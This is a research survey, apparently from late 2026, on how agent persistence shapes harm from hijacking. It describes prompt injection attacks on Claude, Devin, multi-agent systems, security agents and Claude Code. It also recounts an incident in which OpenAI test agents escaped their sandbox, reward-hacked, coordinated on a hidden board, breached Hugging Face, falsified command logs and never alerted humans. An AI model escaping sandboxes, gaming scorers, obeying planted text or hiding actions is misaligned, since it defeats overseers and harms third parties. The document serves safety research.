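| Remove advice from all errors | 18% | 34% |
| Remove advice from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Remove it from refusals and remember what was refused | 0% | 82% |

The reviewing model stopped most circumvention, but only by blocking nearly everything. It was given the same text as the agent and was no better at telling a refusal from a fault. The harness can tell them apart because it issues the refusals itself, so it can give the advice only after faults. This change alone reduced circumvention from 63% to 18%, about the rate without any advice.

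The last remedy eliminates the remaining 18%. The harness keeps a record of each result it has refused and blocks every later call that would produce it. The design guaranteed this outcome, because the test harness could always recognise a refused result. A real harness would need rules that describe results instead of particular tools, and these are harder to write. It is more informative that the record had almost no downside, because it never led the harness to block an agent that was recovering from a fault. The harness still had to block later calls in 15% of the runs with a refusal, so some agents kept looking for another route without any encouragement.

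In their real software, the researchers also compared a policy about one tool with a policy about the result. When the policy covered only the tool for moving files, two newer models got the file into the shared folder in 21 of 40 runs by choosing another tool from the start, so they never saw a refusal. When the policy covered every tool that could write to the folder, the file did not reach the folder in any of 60 runs, although agents still tried.

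### An outsider who only causes failures

An attacker can exploit an agent's persistence without planting a goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who can make a protective step fail but can't give the agent instructions. For example, an agent is supposed to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner stops working. The agent can wait, find another scanner, or upload the report unscanned.

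When the protective step failed, agents across seven models went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%), compared with 9 of 247 runs (4%) when a random step failed instead. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, they still completed the user's task, so the user would probably not have noticed anything wrong. In later tests, agents sometimes still planned the unprotected action after the system had notified them that the protection was missing.

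This attacker has much less control than one who plants a goal. The report still goes where the user wanted, but without the check. The remedy is also similar to the harness's memory. Ma and colleagues built a system that checks the required protections immediately before each sensitive action, whichever tool the agent uses. Their final test had 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without this system and none in the 576 runs with it.

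### When the blocked agent has been hijacked

The argument about resourcefulness depends on what a hijacked agent does when it meets an obstacle. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers ran an agent five times on each of 14 ordinary tasks in every condition. In one condition, outside text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. In their main example of such a conflict, the user wants to send money to Alice, but the planted text names Mallory. A guard tested whether the agent would still propose the same action if outside text had less influence on it, and could block the action if not.

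The attacker got the planned result in 17 of 70 runs without the guard and in 2 of 70 with it. The guard blocked an unauthorised action in 13 runs, and in 12 of them the agent went on to do what the user had authorised.

A hijacked agent appears to return to its user's task when it is blocked. That would make sense, because the user's request is still in the prompt. It would also weaken the argument that a capable hijacked agent keeps looking for ways around a block.

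But 13 runs are very few. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents that return to the user's task would run from 64% to almost 100%, and they aren't independent, because each task was repeated five times and as few as three tasks could have produced all 13. The researchers also used one fixed directive, whereas a real attacker might adapt it to the agent.

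The type of goal probably helped too. When a guard blocks a payment to Mallory, an obvious next step is to pay Alice, as the user asked. But if a guard blocks a message containing secret keys, the most obvious next step might be to send the keys another way.

The guard also makes the result hard to interpret. It could block further attempts at the attacker's action, so the agent may have had no other route to find. The published counts cover only how the runs ended, so they don't show how often an agent retried the attacker's action before returning to the user's task.

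The guard also mistakenly blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and the agent failed to achieve the authorised result in all nine runs. Blocked goals rarely succeeded in this experiment, whether they came from the user or an attacker, so the results give no sign that a hijacked agent gives up more easily than one working for its user.

In a few runs, a flaw in the tested version of the guard opened another route. The guard sometimes failed to check the action right after it had intervened, and agents took 18 important actions in these gaps. Fifteen had a result the user had authorised, two had the result the attacker wanted, and one had neither. The 18 come from all the conditions with the guard on, most of which had no conflicting text, so we can learn little about hijacked agents from the 15 authorised results. The two results the attacker wanted show that an agent can still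 carry out an attacker's action right after a guard intervenes.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that hijacked agents find other routes when blocked. In about 60 cases with malicious skills, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time when a guard kept a record of what it had refused and 19.3% when it didn't, a difference of only about four cases.

A search of the research literature in December 2026 found no experiment that varied both whether an agent had been hijacked and whether something blocked it. Such an experiment would give the same agent the same goal and the same obstacle, but the goal would come from the user in half the runs and from planted text in the other half. It would leave at least one other route open and count how often the agent looked for it. The scenarios in *From Denial to Detour* would be suitable if some requests came from planted text.

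Until someone tests hijacked agents this way, the best estimate comes from agents that nobody attacked. In *From Denial to Detour*, these agents used a second tool in 21% to 74% of runs after a failure with no stated reason, and in 3% to 30% after a clear refusal. A hijacked agent might come close to these rates if the planted goal looks like part of its job. It would probably try less hard if the goal looked suspicious.

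Resourcefulness can also work against the attacker. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger agent often completed the user's task by a route that avoided the steps the attacker needed it to take. Its skill at finding shortcuts helped the user because it was still pursuing the user's goal.

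## What have red teams and real attackers got hijacked agents to do?

Many people have hijacked agents and described what the agents did, including how some dealt with obstacles. Most were researchers on red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a few were criminals.

The harm in such a case can come from the detail in the attacker's text, the agent's existing permissions, or its initiative. We can test for initiative by imagining a literal agent that has the same permissions and follows every planted instruction exactly, but stops when it reaches something the text doesn't cover. If that agent would have done the same harm, initiative doesn't explain it. A literal repository assistant would send out the project's keys if a planted comment gave their location and a destination address, but not if the comment mentioned only "the keys".

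Researchers mostly publish attacks that worked, so these cases can't show how often hijacks succeed. That makes the failures included in some accounts especially useful.

### Programs that would not start

The earliest clear case of a hijacked agent solving a problem for its attacker comes from *ZombAIs*, an October 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger tested the first version of Claude that could use a computer. He wanted it to visit a web page, then download and start a program that would give an outsider control of the machine.

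Rehberger's first attempts failed because they relied on Claude downloading the program with typed commands, and Claude objected that the address was untrusted. He then tried a page with a single sentence, which asked the computer to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude downloaded the file but looked for it in the wrong folder. Without being told to, it searched for the file and changed its permissions so that it could run, then launched it as the page had asked.

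Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, did something similar in 2025. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger asked it to look into a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool. Devin followed the link to Rehberger's site, downloaded the program and tried to run it, but got a permission error. Devin opened another terminal, gave the file permission to run and tried again. The program then ran and gave Rehberger control of Devin's machine.

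Devin had solved one problem for the attacker, but in early tests it soon cancelled the program, which cut the connection. Rehberger got around this by preparing commands that would run as soon as the program connected.

An agent that followed its instructions literally would have stopped in both tests, at the missing file or the denied permission. But these obstacles were small. Downloaded programs on Linux often lack permission to run, and changing that is routine. Rehberger could have added one line to the planted text telling the agents to do it, so the attack didn't depend much on their initiative.

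Leaving out instructions may still help the attacker, because text with fewer instructions can look less suspicious. Claude balked at the attempts that involved typed commands but accepted the vague request, then typed commands of its own to finish the job. If an agent fills in missing steps, an attacker can omit the ones that would reveal the attack. A more resourceful agent could therefore be easier to hijack, as well as more likely to complete the attacker's task. This is one informal comparison on an old model, but Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that Rehberger later used the same planted text unchanged against another coding agent.

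Other tests by Rehberger required much less resourcefulness from the agent. In *AI ClickFix*, the planted page spelled out the steps, and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed them. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin exposed the files on its machine to the internet after reading a second set of instructions the attacker had prepared for that stage.

### A group that does what its members refuse

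Some systems divide a task among several agents. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. An orchestrator, usually another language model, decides which agent acts next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) hijacked such systems with fake error messages.

In the simplest version, the user asks for the contents of a file. The file contains a fake access error, a claim that running the file is the only way to read it, and a program that gives the attacker control of the computer. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator, which tells the code-running agent to run the file. Some of Lian and colleagues' tests also paired an error message with advice, but here the attacker writes both.

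Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks in five configurations, using four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. They ran each version of the attack ten times. In the main test, a web page led the agents to the malicious file. The average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the configuration. The rates published for individual models average higher, between 49% and 77%. Three older forms of planted text succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

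The same models often refused when the user asked for the harmful act directly. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and carried out none of them, but in the hijacked groups it ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of runs. Google's two models never refused a direct request, so being in a group made less difference to their behavior.

A group of agents can carry out a request that its members would refuse, because the request's apparent source changes as it is passed along. It starts as a stranger's text, becomes a colleague's report of an error, and reaches the code-running agent as an order from the orchestrator. Warnings can also fail to reach the orchestrator. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program.

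Agents in these groups recovered from errors and refusals in ways that helped the attacker. In one run, an agent reasoned that running the file could be unsafe, so it created a harmless stand-in and read that instead. When the result wasn't what the user had asked for, the agent went back to the original file. Another attempt failed because the file couldn't be found, but the group kept trying and eventually ran the attacker's program. In a different run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

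A literal group would have stopped at those refusals. But Triedman and colleagues chose these runs as examples and didn't count how many there were. In the standard attack, the planted text supplied both the program and the instruction to run it, so a literal group that believed the error message would have done the same harm. The agents were also trying to show the user a file rather than help an attacker. In earlier tests, several hijacked agents returned to the user's task when something went wrong. These agents had no reason to do so, because they had mistaken the attacker's goal for a step in that task.

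Better orchestrators completed more attacks. In one framework, Triedman and colleagues also tried a longer attack, in which the agents had to compile a profile of the user and send it out. Averaged over the other conditions, this succeeded in about 22% of runs with GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator and 37% with GPT-4o. They suggest that more advanced orchestrators are more reliable at attacks with several steps. However, GPT-4o raised the success rate of the shorter attack by about the same proportion, from roughly 35% to 58%, so GPT-4o may simply have been more likely to act on the error message.

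Taking initiative also exposed one group of agents to an attack it could have avoided. The user asked it to describe a harmless file, which it did. It then explored the folder without being asked, found a malicious file and ran it.

### Agents that look for security flaws

People deliberately use security agents to examine code and servers they don't trust. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked a framework for agents that probe other computers for weaknesses. They planted text in a page on a web server that the agent examined. All 14 variants of the attack worked at first. None worked after the researchers added four layers of defence, but they had designed those defences with these attacks in mind.

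In the main example, the page presented an encoded command as evidence of a security flaw. The agent decoded the command and recognised that it would open a connection to the server. It then prepared to run the command, because its job was to exploit any flaw it found. The researchers intervened at that point, less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

The agent understood what the command would do but misjudged whom it would harm, so its skill didn't protect it here. The attack didn't depend on that skill either, because the planted text contained the whole command. In another variant, the agent wrote the attack program itself, including code to handle errors and keep the connection open. That contributed a lot to the attack, but the agent wasn't overcoming an obstacle, and the other variants show that an attacker could manage without this help.

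AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a 2026 attack on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both ran in modes where an AI classifier, instead of the user, approves most commands. The researchers asked each agent to test the security of a copy of a real open-source library. To the copy they had added a malicious program, decoy material to make the program look harmless, and a note in the documentation recommending a security check that started the program when run.

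The agents found the note, examined the files, decided they were safe and ran them. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran it.

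The researchers expected safeguards to catch an explicit order to run something, so the planted text didn't contain one. The agents had to decide for themselves that the recommended check would help with the review. That took little initiative, and an agent that followed the documentation literally would have done the same. The attack relied mostly on the researchers' deception. They prepared part of it because Claude Code often inspects programs before running them, so a more careless agent would have been easier to attack.

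The AI Now Institute repeated the attack many times "with success", but published no success rate. The demonstration also ended once the program had started, so it didn't test whether the agent would have helped with anything further.

In a much cruder attack, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. A literal agent would have obeyed the instruction, which required no initiative beyond finding the files.

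### Planted text on the open web

Real attackers have so far written fairly simple injections. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in an archive of the public web. Most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. One was potentially devastating, but Google thought it unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive doesn't cover the major social media sites, where users write most of the text.

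The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections on live sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Their aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Several sites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tooling. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Searches like these find planted text but don't measure how many agents obeyed it.

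In 2026 the security company Zscaler found two campaigns targeting AI agents on live websites, one of them a scam that tried to get agents to pay small sums in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make such payments, told it to help programmers with coding problems, and let it decide how to use its tools. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

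The agents needed little initiative, because the planted text led them through the payment. A researcher at Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers might have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits. If so, the agents wouldn't have needed to find a way around those limits.

### Malware that used its victims' agents

The largest known attack to use victims' own AI agents for part of the work began in August 2025, when an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware used ordinary code to collect access tokens and other secrets from each computer it ran on. It also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks turned off and told it to list files that might be worth stealing.

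The malware gave the agent its orders directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. In one way it should have been easier than a hijack, because the prompt contained only the attacker's request and none from the user. The orders became broader during the attack. The first version listed places to search and kinds of files to look for, while a later one was a more general request for text files of potential interest.

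AI agents accounted for few of the secrets exposed in the s1ngularity attack, although Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes the malware as moving beyond simple scripts to use the problem-solving abilities of AI tools. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a cloud security company's analysis of more than a thousand victims, found that the agents helped steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases. The attacker got over 20,000 files this way, but they contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets, which was below 5% of the more than 2,000 exposed in the whole attack. Wiz found no sign that the files had led to any cryptocurrency theft, although the first version of the agents' orders had included files related to digital wallets.

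Some of the failures were unrelated to the agents' abilities. About half the victims had no suitable agent installed. Some agents had no credit or no working login, or had a setting that still needed the user's approval. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs. Wiz linked some refusals to a version of the orders that presented the search as authorised security testing, so the attempt to sound legitimate seems to have backfired.

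Other failures are more relevant to resourcefulness. Almost a quarter of the runs with Google's Gemini failed because, by default, the tool could read only the folder it was working in. In many other runs, agents from all three companies searched only Nx's own folder, returned 14 or 15 harmless files and stopped. This satisfied the wording of the request but was of no use to the attacker. A persistent agent that clearly understood what the attacker wanted would have looked elsewhere.

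The malware's ordinary code did far more damage. It exposed GitHub tokens belonging to more than 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories. The attackers carried out this second stage with a simple script and didn't need the victims' agents.

### How often does initiative explain the harm?

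Sometimes an attacker needs only the permissions an agent already has. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome run one of nine built-in tasks by faking a user's click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the tasks could read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack didn't require persuading the model or having it solve a problem.

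The table applies the literal-agent test to the main cases.

| Case | What the agent added | Would a literal agent have done the same harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, 2024 | Found the program and made it runnable | No |
| Devin, 2025 | Made the program runnable | No |
| Groups of agents, 2025 | Got past refusals and errors in some runs | Usually |
| Security-testing agents, 2025 | Wrote the attack program in one variant | Usually |
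| Nx malware, 2025 | Chose which files to list | Almost all of it |
| Claude Code and Codex, 2026 | Decided that the planted check was useful | Probably |
| Cryptocurrency scam, 2026 | Little | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Nothing | Yes |

The agent's initiative was essential in two of the eight cases, both demonstrations by the same researcher, and in some runs of a third. In the only case with a large measured loss, it accounted for less than 5% of the stolen secrets. The attacker's preparation and the agent's permissions explain most of the remaining damage.

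These proportions may not hold for hijacks in general. There are only eight cases, and the way red teams work may make initiative look less important than it is. A researcher who can watch the agent fail will usually revise the planted text until it works, so the finished attack contains a solution to every obstacle that came up. Rehberger did this when Devin kept cancelling the program. A more resourceful agent might have overcome the same obstacles without the revisions.

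Criminals can rehearse in the same way if they can get a copy of the agent, but they can't rehearse on every victim's computer. An agent's initiative should help them most when they don't know where the valuable files are or what obstacles there are to reaching them. The Nx attacker was in that position, with over a thousand unfamiliar computers to search, and the agents of August 2025 were not much help. Newer agents would probably search more thoroughly, but greater skill wouldn't have helped on computers with no agent or no working login, and it wouldn't have made Claude less likely to refuse the search.

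## What happened when resourceful agents pursued a goal nobody had given them?

In most of the attacks in the last section, the agent's own initiative added little to the harm. Agents did far more on their own in an incident with no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents broke out of the test. They got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and other agents later took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI had asked them only to solve the test problems.

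Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a technical report gives the details. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

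### From one note to a research cluster

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to get a piece of hidden data called a flag. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But they all shared one service, a store for installing software packages, which they used as a foothold.

The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent needed a file it couldn't download. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The table lists events from that note onward, with dates from OpenAI's technical report and Wijk and colleagues' account.

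| Date | What the agents did or reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | None known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July alert didn't grasp the significance of the notes |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert the next day led staff to the test, which they let run |
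| 4 July | Crashed the store through heavy use | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | None known |
| 9 July | Took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | None known |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online | None known |
| 11–13 July | Got into Hugging Face's servers, private data and code | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
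| 13 July | Gained administrator rights over the rebuilt store | None known |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

Less than 13 hours after an agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took four private code repositories, some private data, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

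OpenAI didn't connect any of this to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Activity from a separate test finally alerted the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack found keys that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to get into the research cluster. What one agent gains can therefore outlast its session and pass to agents with other tasks.

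This is close to a total loss as defined earlier, since the agents started with permission to install software and ended with control of servers that nobody had given them access to. But OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Modal said the isolation between its customers had held. Agents changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but the change never reached a release. They also planted a substitute program in OpenAI's package store, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. 80,000 Hours notes that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. The agents mostly gained access and secrets, which they used to look for more.

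The clearest evidence of how the agents dealt with a blocked route comes from early July, when OpenAI removed the shared credentials, closed the path to administrator rights and wiped the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way to the internet, using routes OpenAI hadn't known about.

The agents gave up more easily at the end. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that its line of attack no longer worked. But by then, most of the agents that had organised the attack had stopped running.

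### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

Reward hacking had already earned rewards in training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way, which earned it a reward. OpenAI later found that such probing had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model in the incident.

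That model was an internal research prototype, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to work with other agents and to be persistent, as the long-running model described earlier was. Persistence did the most harm on tasks with no proper solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

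Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its customers' agents can, so an agent that had run out of legitimate ideas could keep working for days. The agents that reasoned most were the most likely to use the board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they came to believe that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. Observers first assumed that the agents had broken in to steal answers, and Platformer was among those that corrected this after Wijk and colleagues' report.

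Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It also classified 66 as interested in credentials or infrastructure that might be generally useful, which fits instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve almost any goal.

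Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist, because they were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had.

Hägele and colleagues found that agents' failures become less coherent the longer they work, which would limit the harm a hijacked agent could do. These agents did drift, and one noted that its original task had turned into work for a "swarm". They also got in each other's way. But they drifted towards more access, and hundreds of them kept working in roughly the same direction because they shared the same mistake about the scorer.

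### What the agents gained by working together

Press reports of the incident usually cite 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages and 700 attackers. All three figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who add some qualifications.

Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main board between 8 and 13 July. The figure of over 70,000 includes both messages and files. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and think they missed a few thousand more. The figure of roughly 700 attackers comes from a language model that read about 1,300 transcripts.

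When an agent posts a discovery on a board, every agent that reads the board can use it. Suppose 10,000 agents independently look for a way past a barrier, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of about 99% that at least one succeeds. Once that agent posts its method, the others can get past the barrier too.

The agents also divided up the work. One, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI redacted, sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

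### A go-ahead from another agent

In the episode closest to a hijack, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, reasoning that its task concerned the test program, not an outside company, and that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

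OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could be manipulated, because they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. The agent that posted "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face's servers or over the other agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* classifies outside content with that kind of influence as an attack. A person with access to the board could have posted the same word, and the agent would have had little way to tell the difference.

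The agent had already chosen the action, however, so the "GO" message removed its reason for holding back rather than planting a goal. The best comparison is the forged emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, which often worked by falsely stating that the user had given permission. If an agent is already inclined to do what an attacker wants, the attacker might need only to fake that permission.

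It is also hard to know how much the message mattered. Most agents joined the attack without waiting for anyone's approval, so this one might have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many agents paused over a scruple or how many of those resumed.

In other cases, agents accepted requests that went against their own tasks. The group wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its answer, and some agents agreed to end their runs to find out. One still had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but agreed after the others urged it to sacrifice itself. Another tried to put off a risky experiment for two hours, but apparently went through with it after a third agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

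These cases are better evidence that one agent's text can redirect another, because the agents gave up a chance at their original goal. The sacrifice may have seemed small to them, though, since many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and others were close to the end of their budgets.

Most agents didn't need redirecting. Wijk and colleagues examined the motives of 100 agents and found that only 25 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The board mainly helped agents pursue a goal they already shared.

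Some agents noticed that they couldn't trust names on the board. After one accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. But proving which agent wrote a message doesn't give that agent the right to authorise a break-in.

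### The agents that declined

One agent found the board but judged the attack clearly unethical and did not take part. OpenAI found that a few agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

Agents sometimes stopped each other by objecting. An agent that had gained access to an email account proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to object. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. Yet the agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough in breaking into the company's servers.

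Such restraint was rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in, and some of the rest may have been busy with other things. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials.

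No agent reported the problem to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one.

About nine in ten of the agents on the board ran on the same research model, so those that joined the attack and those that declined were probably similarly skilled. Their skill made the attack possible but didn't determine which agents took part.

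### How much carries over to a planted goal?

A hijacked agent built on the same model would be just as able to find unknown flaws, collect credentials and move from one system to the next. The incident therefore removes most of the doubt about whether agents can turn a small foothold into a large loss. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so for an attacker.

OpenAI had trained the agents to earn high scores, and the break-in looked like a way to get one, so they had a strong reason to continue even after they recognised that it was out of scope. A repository assistant that recognises a stranger's request for secret keys has no such reason to comply. The agents had also been asked to exploit software, so breaking into a server was much closer to their assigned work than it would be to an assistant's task of summarising bug reports.

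The scale of this attack also mattered. It used hundreds of agents, some of which ran for days, whereas a planted comment might hijack one agent for one session. A lone agent would have had to make every discovery itself. An attacker who hijacked many agents at once might get some of the same benefits, but only if the agents could communicate.

Reduced safeguards are probably the largest difference. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the instructions and checks that its products use. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

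The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. They would probably have achieved far less, because each agent relied on what the others had found, although one agent was enough to leave the first note.

The 100-fold figure should also be treated cautiously. OpenAI's technical report calls a similar result with the Codex harness preliminary, and compares it with the short, generic prompts that researchers use. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate or the number of runs, and the wording "can drop" suggests a best case. The test also measured what models did when nobody was trying to mislead them. A system prompt that tells an agent to stay within bounds may work less well against planted text designed to override it than against the agent's own bad decisions.

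The agents' response to messages from sources without authority is the behaviour most directly relevant to hijacking. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original permissions when they encounter persuasive peers or exposed credentials. An agent needs the same habits to resist a hijack.

### What the investigations left out

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The period excluded the first notes in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The questions OpenAI agreed to also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company's safeguards worked.

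The first transcripts that OpenAI chose for the investigators contained about 30% of the relevant activity, and the final set contained over 90%. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, with a few exceptions they identify, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

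Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for three people. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of motives and attackers are therefore less certain than the broad course of events, which OpenAI reconstructed separately from its own records.

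METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and nothing about what OpenAI's staff were thinking. The accompanying post does quote the models, but it doesn't cover the staff's thinking either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test. Wijk and colleagues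 say the instructions did require agents to use the intended flaw.

According to The Peak, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that public evidence can't rule out that agents set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI after the cut-off date of 12 July. OpenAI says that it removed the footholds it knew of, began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, and shut down the research model that drove the attack and related models. Nobody has published evidence that such a deployment existed, but the outside investigators couldn't look for one.

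OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra personally considers it more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking over an AI company. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be able to set up a hidden deployment that keeps running inside such a company.

The case for this rests on how far the agents' cooperation and ambition had grown, and on their efforts to falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record of some commands differ from what ran. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely expressed an aim of hiding from people, which a hidden deployment would require. Cotra worries that they could easily have had that aim. This forecast is about agents' own goals,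 but an attacker who planted the aim of staying hidden would supply what these agents mostly lacked.

### Other incidents of 2026

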